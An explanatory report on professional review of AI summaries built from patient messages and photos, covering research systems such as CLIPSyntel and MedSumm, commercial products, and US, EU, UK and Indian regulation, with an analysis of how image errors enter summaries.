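# Professional review of AI clinical summaries made from patient queries and images

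## What these tools do and what their makers say about medical review

An AI clinical summary is a short text that a program writes from longer material, such as a patient's message, old notes or a scan report, so that a clinician does not have to start from the original. Some programs also analyze images, such as a photo of a rash, and add what they detect to the summary. These programs make mistakes, and the companies and researchers who develop them usually say that a professional must check the output. Professional review means that a qualified clinician checks the output and can correct or reject it.

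Suppose a woman with a sore throat sends her doctor a three-hundred-word message through a clinic's website. She says when the pain began, what she has taken for it, that her son had a similar illness the week before, and that penicillin once gave her hives. She attaches a photo of her open mouth. The doctor receives a two-line summary: "Sore throat for five days with swollen tonsils. Patient asks whether she needs antibiotics."

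Her message is a patient query, in which a patient describes a problem and asks for help. The software that shortened it is a summary tool, and the message and photo together are the source of the summary. The tool is multimodal, meaning that it takes in more than one kind of input. The AI model inside such a tool is now usually a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and writes text.

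If neither the photo nor the message supports the words "swollen tonsils", they are a hallucination, a statement without support in the source. The summary also leaves out the reaction to penicillin, a drug the doctor might well prescribe. Leaving out a clinically relevant fact like this is called an omission. A doctor who reads only the two-line summary can't catch either error. She would have to open the message and the photo, which the tool was meant to spare her. Any arrangement for professional review has to deal with this conflict, and much depends on the review point, the place in the workflow where the check happens.

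### CLIPSyntel and MedSumm

Researchers have worked on shortening patients' questions since 2019, at first using only text. A group centered on the Indian Institute of Technology Patna, which included doctors, added images in two papers from December 2023 and January 2024. Both systems are now outdated, and their performance does not show how well a current model would do. They are still useful to study because readers can trace each step by which a photo becomes a phrase in a summary.

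Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues (2023) assembled the earlier system, CLIPSyntel, from parts that already existed. One part is CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to make the two lists similar when the phrase fits the image. The other part is a large language model. The pipeline runs as follows:

1. CLIP compares the patient's photo with the names of 18 conditions, and the pipeline keeps the closest match.
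2. The language model receives the name of that condition and lists its symptoms and the relevant tests.
3. A filter discards some of that list.
4. The language model receives the patient's words along with the remaining facts and writes the summary. Its instructions tell it to work in symptoms of the condition from step 1.

Step 1 picks the condition *c* with the largest sim(*f*(*I*), *g*(*c*)), where *f*(*I*) is the list of numbers for the image, *g*(*c*) is the list for the condition's name, and sim measures how similar the two lists are. Because some condition always scores highest, even a photo of a healthy throat or a thumb over the lens gets one of the 18 names unless someone sets a minimum similarity.

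The last step is the most worrying. If CLIP mistakes the woman's tonsils for mouth ulcers, step 2 will correctly list the symptoms of mouth ulcers, and step 4 will add some of them to her summary even though she has none of them. Only the first step has made an error. The false symptoms read as fluently as the rest of the summary, so the doctor has good reason to think the patient reported them.

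Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues (2024) dropped the intermediate label in *MedSumm*. An image encoder, a network that condenses a picture, turns the photo into a list of 768 numbers. Another layer converts these into a list of 4,096 numbers, the format the language model uses for each word or piece of a word. The language model then processes the picture much as if it were one more word in the query. On the image side, the team trained only the converting layer. They adapted the language model with QLoRA, which compresses a model and trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and they tried five open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

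MedSumm takes queries that mix Hindi and English, as many Indian patients do, and summarizes them in English. Each output also includes a brief note on the condition in the picture.

A clinic running CLIPSyntel could show a clinician the label from step 1 next to the photo and ask whether it is right, which takes a few seconds. MedSumm has no comparable intermediate step. The note *T* is the closest equivalent, but the model writes it alongside the summary, so a correct note does not guarantee that the summary agrees with it.

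### Where the pictures came from

Both papers use the same 3,015 queries. The team started with 226,395 exchanges on HealthCareMagic, an online forum where patients ask doctors questions. Doctors on the team chose 18 visible complaints that are hard to put into words and sorted them into four groups: ear, nose and throat; eye; limb; and skin. Software then selected posts that mention the relevant body parts and corrected the spelling in those posts.

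The team found the pictures with Bing's image search, not from the patients on the forum, and medical students verified them. Annotators then added a sentence to the query referring to the picture, such as "Please see what happened to my tonsils in the image below". They also revised the reference summaries, the human-written texts that researchers use to score a tool's output, to mention what the picture shows. For MedSumm, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite the English queries in mixed Hindi and English. Annotators rated 80 of the results and gave the language mixing an average of 3.2 points out of 5.

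So the text and the picture come from different people, and no patient wrote the sentence that joins them. This is a defensible way to start research on a new task, since real patient messages are confidential, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the procedure openly. But it rules out most conclusions about real use, because the annotators chose each picture to fit the words. A real patient's photo may show something she never mentioned or contradict her account, and in those cases the picture matters most and misreading it does the most harm. Every picture in the data also belongs to one of the 18 complaints, whereas a clinic can't limit the photos it receives to a fixed list.

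Photos found in a web search are also likely to be clearer than those patients take at home. Stanford Medicine's *Explore SEAL Apps* describes an app designed to address this problem. An AI model rates each photo of a skin complaint, and the patient retakes the photo until it is good enough to send to the care team.

*M3Retrieve* (Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reuses the 3,015 queries in a benchmark for medical search, where a system has to find the right summary among some 229,000. It describes the queries as "curated samples", each with "a relevant medical image". Readers of that description could easily take the images for the patients' own.

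### What the two papers advise

The CLIPSyntel paper warns that a misread image could lead to serious or even fatal misinformation. Both papers caution that an image outside the 18 conditions may produce errors in the summary, and that a medical expert should verify the output. The researchers' own evaluators found unsupported statements in MedSumm's summaries. The MedSumm paper calls expert verification prudent, "particularly in high-stakes scenarios", and describes the model as a tool, not a substitute for medical professionals.

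This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Clinicians have to know that a scenario is high-stakes before giving it extra care, and they may learn that only from the summary. A sore throat looks routine until the clinician reads, deep in the original message, that the patient can't swallow. The warning about the 18 conditions has the same weakness, because whoever receives the summary has to look at the photo to tell whether it was within the tool's range.

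Neither paper specifies who should verify the summaries. The reviewer could be the doctor who will answer the patient, a nurse, or a specialist in the kind of image concerned. Nor do the papers specify whether the check should happen before or after the summary reaches the doctor, or whether the reviewer should see the patient's message and photo as well as the summary. Clinics that adopt such a tool will have to decide these questions themselves, since methods papers are not expected to settle them.

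### Models and products in 2025 and 2026

Current models no longer need a list of 18 conditions. MedGemma, Google's family of open models for developers of medical software, joins an image encoder to a language model as MedSumm does, but on a far larger scale. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the encoder was trained on images that included chest X-rays and dermatology and ophthalmology images. Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced the newer version in January 2026 in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*.

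On its *MedGemma* developer page, Google lists patient interviewing, triage and summarisation among the possible uses, but adds that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" for interpreting images. Google DeepMind calls all outputs preliminary and in need of "independent verification". Those warnings are addressed to developers, so a clinician who uses a product built on MedGemma will see them only if the developer passes them on.

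Among commercial products, Prava Medical's Dermflow comes closest to the sore-throat example. It asks the patient questions, combines the answers with the photo, and writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a management summary. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant* (2026) tested it on 87 images from two dermatology databases. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 86.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, a general vision-language model.

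That comparison favors Dermflow because Claude received the pictures without any patient history. When both systems had the same history and the correct diagnosis, their management plans scored about equally well, so the gap mainly reflects the value of the history. As with CLIPSyntel more than two years earlier, the words paired with the pictures came from someone other than the patient. Here, clinicians wrote the histories in precise medical language. Two of the authors helped to develop Dermflow. The researchers treat the figures as a best case and want studies with real patients before clinical use. They call the output "decision-ready" but do not specify what a dermatologist should check before deciding.

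With Doximity Ask, an assistant for clinicians, the clinician uploads the photo. The tool returns possible diagnoses, or a description worded for the medical record. Doximity calls this "a clinical aid, not a diagnostic read" in *Turn a Rash Photo Into a Differential* (2026), and tells users to verify any finding that will change management with a formal radiology or cardiology interpretation. That works for an X-ray or a heart tracing, but the notice names no equivalent for a rash. However, a clinician who has just photographed a rash during an examination can compare the text with the patient's skin, and so is better placed to check it than someone reading a two-line summary.

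OpenAI's written rules are more restrictive. It released ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals and other health organisations, in January 2026, according to Axios's *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026). The product can summarise patient information, and OpenAI states that final decisions always remain with the clinician. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, interprets OpenAI's terms as forbidding customers to analyse medical images with the product and requiring them to independently verify every output before basing a clinical decision on it. Whether a patient's phone photo counts as a medical image would depend on the contract's exact wording, which a clinic should settle before uploading any.

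Much like the Patna group, these makers hold the clinician responsible and leave her to decide how to do the checking. A few makers are more specific. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, that interviews the patient but withholds medical advice. The system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient, which a clinician reviews when it suits her. She does this in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that the Google team designed with clinicians. This arrangement makes clear who reviews the drafts, when, and with what information, although the team tested it with actors instead of patients.

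Accurx, a British company that supplies online request forms to general practices, avoids much of the problem of checking summaries because its AI doesn't write them. According to Accurx's *How AI helps your GP understand your request*, the AI only generates follow-up questions, five at most. Practice staff then read the full request, so the tool doesn't save them any reading.

### Where a summary can go

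Tiwari, Saha and colleagues (2023) at the Patna institute produced one-line summaries, averaging about 17 words, of consultations that include images (*Experience and Evidence are the eyes of an excellent summarizer!*). They meant the summaries to help users of health websites judge whether an old conversation resembles their own case, and an error does little harm there. The same kind of summary can also be used in a clinic, where an error does more harm, and how much depends on which of four places the summary goes to.

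CLIPSyntel and MedSumm assume that their summaries will go to a clinician's inbox. The closest tools in wide use handle only text and draft replies instead of summaries. WashU IT reports that clinicians at BJC and Washington University in St. Louis receive more than 5 million patient messages a year. Software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, drafts replies using the message and the patient's record. A physician or another member of the care team reviews, edits or discards each draft, and the software never sends one itself. The reviewer has to deal with the patient's message anyway, so the source is at hand.

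In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated AI-drafted replies to 51 messages. Two systems run by the institution itself did better than Epic's, but the researchers still concluded that human review "remains necessary" before a reply is sent.

Reviewers who check a summary against the patient's original message may now be reading text partly written by a model. At Vanderbilt Health, an assistant that went live at a first clinic in April 2026 asks patients a few questions and drafts their message, which they can edit or decline.

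Practices sort patient-portal messages by machine because staff cannot read them all in time, according to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026). In Britain, more than 1,500 practices use eConsult, an online form that accepts free text and photo uploads, according to eConsult's *Service Definition Document* (2025). The *Service Definition Document* (2026) for GP Triage, a competitor, describes an AI module that summarises patients' responses and supplies structured data for classifying requests. Patchs AI automates parts of triage and is "intended to assist, not replace human decision-making", according to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025).

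When summaries are used to order a queue, an error can harm a patient before any doctor opens the case. If the summary of the sore-throat message leaves out the trouble swallowing, the request may wait behind milder ones, and even a careful review the next morning may come too late.

HMH Maestro's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) describes Epic software that summarises notes from past visits and drafts an account of a patient's hospital stay from chart data, for the clinician to review and edit. Another Epic feature listens to the consultation and drafts the visit note. If the first reader misses a false sentence, it stays in the medical record. The next clinician will probably take it for a colleague's observation and may have no photo to check it against.

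Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital group in Houston, reports that its clinicians use an Epic tool to draft plain-language notes on laboratory and imaging results, and can correct and personalise the drafts. Patients can also go directly to a chatbot. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *Health Care Without the Hospital* that neither ChatGPT Health nor Claude has a clinician reviewing its answers in real time. A patient who takes a question to either one is the only person in a position to notice a mistake.

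## Which laws apply when a summary tool reads images or writes to patients

Promising that a clinician will review every output does not settle which laws apply to a summary tool. In the United States, software that interprets a patient's photo generally counts as a medical device, meaning a product regulated because of its medical purpose, even if a doctor checks every word. Software that summarizes only the patient's text can fall outside US device law, but the European Union can treat it as a device too.

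Anyone assessing a tool can begin with four questions:

1. Does the tool analyze an image, or only carry it to the clinician?
2. Who reads the output: a licensed professional, other staff, or the patient?
3. Does the tool recommend a diagnosis, a test or a treatment, or only restate what the patient wrote?
4. Can the reader check what the output rests on?

Under US device law, a tool that analyzes images fails the first criterion for exemption. EU device law depends more on what the output is for, and the rules in India and California depend mainly on who reads it.

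### The US exemption for decision support

In December 2016 Congress took some medical software out of the legal definition of a device. The US regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies that change according to its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance itself is not binding, but its four conditions come from the statute, which is. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four:

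- **Image condition.** The maker does not intend the software to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", or a signal such as a heart tracing.
- **Information condition.** The software displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendation condition.** It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
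- **Review condition.** The professional can "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and so does not rely primarily on them.

The software has to meet all four conditions, and only the review condition concerns the clinician's check. Even a perfect check therefore cannot make up for failing the image condition.

In one FDA example, software drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the patient's diagnosis, age and preferences. A professional reviews, revises and finalizes the plan, and FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against the software. If the software also analyzes a brain scan, FDA oversees it as a device, even though the professional does the same checking.

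In another example, closer to the case of patient photos, software that lists possible diagnoses in order of priority based on how an abnormality looks in an image is a device. Dermflow and Doximity Ask both return possible diagnoses from a photo, so a clinic considering either should ask the company how it interprets this example.

The image condition classifies software by its input, which is only a rough guide to danger. A text summary that omits the sore-throat patient's reaction to penicillin could hurt her more than a mistaken report of swollen tonsils, yet only the tool that interpreted the photo is sure to lose the exemption. One argument for the rule is that a doctor can check a text summary by reading the message, while checking a claim about a scan may take a specialist. That argument is weaker for a phone photo of a throat, which a family doctor can usually judge without one.

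### Whether a phone photo is a medical image

FDA's definition of a medical image covers pictures from scanners and "images acquired for a medical purpose (e.g., pathology, dermatology)". Pictures taken for another reason also count if software processes or analyzes them for a medical purpose.

The woman with the sore throat photographed her mouth to show her doctor, so her picture fits the definition. An old holiday snapshot would also fit if software examined a mole in it. FDA writes that it "generally" reads the term this way, and none of its examples mentions a phone, so a maker could try to argue that such photos fall outside the definition. Still, probably almost any patient's photo would fit once software searches it for signs of illness. The definition applies only to device law, so it does not settle what "medical image" means in a vendor's contract, such as OpenAI's.

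FDA considers assessing or interpreting the clinical relevance of an image to be a form of analysis. Its examples include measuring, enhancing, and telling normal structures from abnormal ones. A tool that writes "swollen tonsils" after examining a photo is telling normal from abnormal.

The same statute, however, separately excludes software that transfers, stores or displays data, so a patient portal does not become a device merely by showing the photo beside a text summary. An app that only prompts the patient for a sharper picture is harder to classify. It does not interpret an illness, but a version that also brightened or cropped the photo would come close to the enhancement and manipulation on FDA's list. The maker of such an app would do well to ask the agency.

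### When a professional reads the image first

FDA treats a tool more leniently if a person has already interpreted the image. In its example, software drafts a summary for the report from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional has to review, revise and finalize the draft. FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion here, meaning the software is legally a device but the agency does not plan to enforce device requirements.

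The software needs this leniency because it gives one specific recommendation, which doesn't meet the recommendation condition, although a list of options would. The leniency applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe two variants of this software that FDA intends to oversee as devices. The first fails the image condition because it analyzes the image itself to produce the findings. The second fails the information condition because it relies on material that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

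A clinic could apply the same idea to photos from patients. If a nurse looks at the woman's picture and writes "both tonsils enlarged, white patches", a tool can summarize that note and the patient's message without interpreting the picture. The example concerns radiology and pathology reports, so extending it to a nurse's note is an inference, but FDA does treat a professional's written annotation of a heart tracing as ordinary medical information. The practical drawback is that someone has to look at every photo before the tool runs.

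### Who reads the output and what they can check

The guidance defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care. This includes nurses and technologists but normally not receptionists, so software that advises reception staff which message to handle first has trouble meeting the recommendation condition, however good its advice is.

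Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and its maker can't use the four-condition exemption. However, FDA still has older policies of not enforcing device requirements for some low-risk patient software, so a patient-facing tool does not always need the agency's permission.

The guidance includes no example of a drafted reply like those Epic's software writes. The maker can argue that the software supports a professional if a clinician has to read and approve each draft before it is sent. That argument fails if the software sends replies directly to patients, because no clinician reads them first.

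A text-only summary for a doctor can meet FDA's conditions more easily. The agency lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet the recommendation condition. In another of its examples, a tool that names a specific antibiotic can receive enforcement discretion if it works from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use and meets the remaining conditions. In the sore-throat case, naming an antibiotic would be dangerous unless the tool also picked up the reaction to penicillin.

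FDA recommends that, to meet the review condition, makers identify the intended user and the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also point out gaps, such as missing or corrupted input. A text-only summary tool should therefore alert the doctor when a patient has attached a photo that the software did not read.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcription of the guidance, describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is still a device, partly because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record or what most influenced its suggestions. A tool that recommends treatment in a two-line summary, with no way for the doctor to return to the patient's message, is open to the same objection.

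FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its output. Faruq and Deoras connect this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook evidence against it. Software that suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain can receive enforcement discretion, but the same software for back pain after an injury cannot. This is awkward for clinics that use summaries to order a queue, because a tool's case for exemption weakens as it gets better at finding patients who need help within the hour, such as someone who can't swallow.

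### Generative AI has no authorized device yet

A vision-language model that writes summaries is generative AI, which produces new text or images. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. A few generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports, have FDA's breakthrough designation, which can speed up a review but does not authorize a sale. A pilot program called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorization.

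A vendor that offers US clinics a generative tool for patient photos should therefore be able to explain why it is legally allowed to sell it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies focus on administrative features and on following established guidelines, which do not trigger device rules.

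On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices. The agency proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not settle which functions are devices. The paper sets no requirements, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The January guidance is therefore still the best indication of how FDA will treat a summary tool.

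The paper is clearer about products built on someone else's model. The company that makes the finished device has to evaluate the device itself, even if the underlying model has already been evaluated. For example, a firm that builds a summary tool on MedGemma could not rely only on Google's own test results.

### State laws that depend on clinician review

California and Texas both give clinician review a legal effect, but the effects differ. California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic or doctor's office produces with generative AI. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how the patient can reach a human. The clinic or office may leave out both statements if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

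AB 3030 does not apply to a summary that only the doctor sees. For replies to patients, it gives clinics a reason to have someone review each draft, but it does not set a standard for how careful that review must be. A clinician who only glances at a draft before approving it might satisfy the law's wording, and the patient would then not receive a warning that could have made her question a mistake.

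Texas's SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's medical record. To use AI this way, they must review all records created with it according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. A second law, HB 149, has required Texas providers since January 2026 to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

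It is debatable whether a summary that only restates the patient's words serves a diagnostic purpose under SB 1188. A summary that reports swollen tonsils from a photo is much harder to defend as non-diagnostic. Neither state's law affects whether the FDA considers the tool a device.

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation determines whether software is a medical device and how risky it is. The AI Act then adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

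Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, but not if it only stores or forwards messages. A summary tool does more than that because it selects the facts the clinician sees, though its maker may argue that it only shortens text.

In the EU, a classification rule called Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. An outside organization called a notified body has to assess any product in class IIa or higher. Rule 11 applies whether the input is a photo or text, and EU law has no counterpart to the US exemption for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations.

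This classification also matters under the AI Act, which treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note from the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are high-risk, including clinical decision-support software. Some class I products may fall outside this category because their makers can certify them without a notified body.

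#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. Makers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
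- stop the system safely.

The maker either builds the necessary measures into the product or specifies them for the clinic to carry out. How strict the measures must be depends on the system's risks, its independence and the setting.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. A summary tool could in principle comply while sending its text straight into the record, if the clinician can recognize and reverse errors. This is more flexible than Texas's duty to review all records made with AI, but stricter in that the maker has to make good oversight possible and cannot just tell clinicians to verify everything. A two-line summary that gives the doctor no access to the photo would be hard to defend under Article 14, since the doctor would have no way to interpret "swollen tonsils" correctly.

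Article 26 also requires clinics and other organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

#### The new dates

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2, 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

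Some tools could come under the rules earlier because the AI Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The rules apply to systems on that list from December 2, 2027. The triage category could include a summary tool that a hospital uses to rank patients in its emergency department, but probably not one for a clinic's routine inbox.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies the grace period for systems already on the market. In general, the high-risk duties cover such a system only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. A clinic that buys a tool before August 2028 may therefore use one that never had to meet Article 14, so it should ask for equivalent features in the contract.

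The Omnibus could also narrow the duties themselves. A new paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection". The limits could therefore apply to Article 14 but not to Article 26, which requires the clinic to appoint competent people to oversee the system. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, and the overall level of protection may not fall.

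The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) objected that medical technologies stayed under the high-risk rules while industrial AI was exempted. It wanted the AI requirements for medical devices to be set only in device law. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would largely achieve this by applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. A clinic planning for 2028 should expect Article 14 to apply and follow both procedures for changes.

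### The United Kingdom and India

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which use an older classification system than the EU's. Software with a medical purpose is a device, but makers can place much of it in class I and certify it themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, NHS England said that using generative AI to summarize would probably make such a product a medical device. The guidance was not about patient messages, but a tool that summarizes a written query does much the same job as one that summarizes a conversation. NHS organizations in England must also assess the clinical risks of health software before they use it, under the DCB0160 standard. This local assessment matters more for Class I products than for those a notified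 body has examined, because no outside body examines Class I products and their certification alone gives a practice little assurance.

British rules may change. A National Commission is advising the UK device regulator, the MHRA, on AI in health care. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, UK and US officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

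India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 are directly relevant to tools such as MedSumm. They bar AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose or manage a patient, but the doctor must deliver the counseling or prescription directly.

These guidelines clearly allow a summary for the doctor, but not an automatic reply that gives medical advice, even if the advice is accurate. A reply that AI drafts and a doctor edits and sends falls in between. The doctor can reasonably claim to be counseling the patient if she has made the advice her own, but that claim is weak if she approves dozens of drafts without reading them. India also regulates software with a medical purpose as a device, so its maker has to do more than keep the doctor in charge of the conversation.

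### One tool in three versions

Return to the woman with the sore throat, and suppose that a company sells its summary tool in three versions.

In the text-only version, the tool condenses the patient's message to "Sore throat for five days. Hives after penicillin. Asks about antibiotics." It displays her photo beside the summary without analyzing it. A doctor reads the summary, which makes no recommendations, and can open the original message with one click. In the United States, the tool is probably not a medical device. In the EU, it probably is one if the company markets it to inform treatment decisions, and the AI Act's high-risk rules would then apply from 2028. NHS England's reasoning suggests that it would also be a device in Britain. India's telemedicine guidelines allow it because the doctor still does the counseling.

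**Text with photo.** The tool now also examines the picture and adds "swollen tonsils" to the summary. This function fails FDA's image condition, even if a doctor reviews the output. FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so the part that condenses her message might remain outside device law. The Texas duties to review and to inform the patient become difficult to avoid. In the EU, the photo makes a medical purpose harder to deny, but a maker that already accepted class IIa for the text version may stay in the same class.

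**Text with photo and a reply.** The tool also writes to the patient: "Your tonsils look swollen. This is probably a virus, and you don't need antibiotics." If the software sends the message itself, it has two separate problems under FDA's guidance, because it uses a photo and because its reader is a patient. California requires the notice about AI, and India does not allow the software to counsel the patient. Separately from its high-risk duties, the EU's AI Act also requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be able to know that it is AI.

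If a doctor reads, corrects and sends the reply, California no longer requires the notice and the Indian objection largely disappears. The Texas duty to inform the patient still applies, and the tool is still a device in the United States because it analyzed the photo.

| Jurisdiction | What brings a tool under the rules | What the rules ask of human review | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FDA) | Analyzing a medical image, advising patients, or failing any other condition of the exemption | A professional must be able to check the basis of recommendations; this does not cure a failed image condition | Statute from 2016; current guidance from January 2026 |
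| California (AB 3030) | Generative AI messages to patients about their health | Review by a licensed or certified provider removes the duty to include an AI notice | Took effect January 2025 |
| Texas (SB 1188) | A practitioner's use of AI for diagnostic purposes | The practitioner reviews all records created with AI and also informs patients | Took effect September 2025 |
| European Union | Device law: a medical purpose. AI Act: a device that needs outside assessment | The maker makes effective oversight possible; the clinic assigns competent people to it | Device law applies now; high-risk AI rules for devices from August 2, 2028 |
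| United Kingdom | A medical purpose, which in NHS England's view probably includes generative summarizing | Device rules set no general duty to approve each output; NHS bodies in England assess clinical risks before use | Regulations of 2002; NHS England guidance from 2025 |
| India | AI that counsels patients or prescribes; device law also covers medical software | A registered doctor delivers the counseling or prescription directly | Telemedicine guidelines from 2020 |

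## How a picture puts an error into a summary

An AI interpretation of a patient's photo can go wrong at any step, from taking the photo to writing the summary. The photo may be too dark to judge, fail to upload, or show the wrong part of the body or a condition the tool doesn't cover. The model may misread a good photo, or report what the patient's words suggest instead of what the photo shows. It tends to write in the same confident tone whatever it concludes. Researchers have measured most of these failures, usually one at a time and mostly on skin photos and chest X-rays.

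### Photos that are unclear, missing or of the wrong thing

Many patient photos are inadequate before any software processes them. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used SCIN, a public collection of skin photos that volunteers took themselves in 2023. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 of the cases, and all three considered the photos good enough to assess in only 318 (44%). Throats are harder to photograph than forearms, so a clinic that accepts throat photos should not expect a larger share to be usable.

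The main reason software does worse on patients' own pictures may be that patients photograph a different mix of conditions, not that the pictures are blurred or badly lit. Dolphin and Knowles cite earlier research that attributed most of the loss to this difference. An app that makes the patient retake a blurred picture therefore solves only part of the problem.

When no photo is attached, a model may describe one anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching any pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added instructions like those common in AI testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini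 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent skin photo, melanoma was among its most common answers.

These models all have successors, which may behave better, but a clinic doesn't have to rely on that. Before running the model, it can use ordinary software to confirm that an image file has arrived.

The summary tool can't confirm that the patient attached the right picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped a model from inventing findings for blank images. But the model still sometimes answered when given a real image of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about, and it began refusing some valid images. Suppose a woman with a sore throat uploads a photo she took of her son's throat the week before. Because the photo clearly shows a throat, the tool will probably summarize it as hers.

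### A wrong label in CLIPSyntel

Even with the right photo, the software may misidentify the condition. *CLIPSyntel* (Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of two ways of identifying it. CLIP's closest match among the 18 conditions was correct 84% of the time. When the team gave CLIP's top three candidates and the patient's message to the language model GPT-3.5 and asked it to choose, accuracy rose to 87%.

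In 1,000 queries, CLIP alone would mislabel about 160 photos, and the second look would reduce that to about 130. Each remaining wrong label adds the symptoms and tests for the wrong condition to the summary, as when CLIP mislabels swollen tonsils as mouth ulcers.

The filter that follows is unlikely to help much. It compares each sentence about the supposed condition with the photo and discards those that are not similar enough. If a photo of a throat looks enough like mouth ulcers to mislead CLIP, sentences about mouth ulcers will probably be similar enough to the photo to pass the filter. The doctor might then read: "Sore throat for five days with painful ulcers inside the cheeks. Patient asks whether she needs antibiotics."

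Nothing in that summary looks wrong. The false symptoms are consistent with each other because they come from a description of a real condition. The language model receives them as text, just as it receives the patient's message, and its instructions don't tell it to mark which facts she reported. In the labeling step, GPT-3.5 reads her message before choosing among the three candidates, so it has a good chance of rejecting a label that conflicts with what she wrote. The wrong labels it does choose will mostly fit her story.

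The 87% figure also overstates accuracy in real use, because the test included only photos of the 18 conditions. If one in five photos in a real inbox showed something else, 200 of every 1,000 would be misidentified for that reason alone. Adding 13% of the other 800 brings the total to about 300.

The paper's scoring does little to discourage guessing. One of its measures gives a summary two points for naming the correct condition, minus one for naming an incorrect condition, and zero for naming none. If a condition has probability *p* of being correct, the expected gain from naming it is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. Few doctors would want a summary to include a diagnosis with only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

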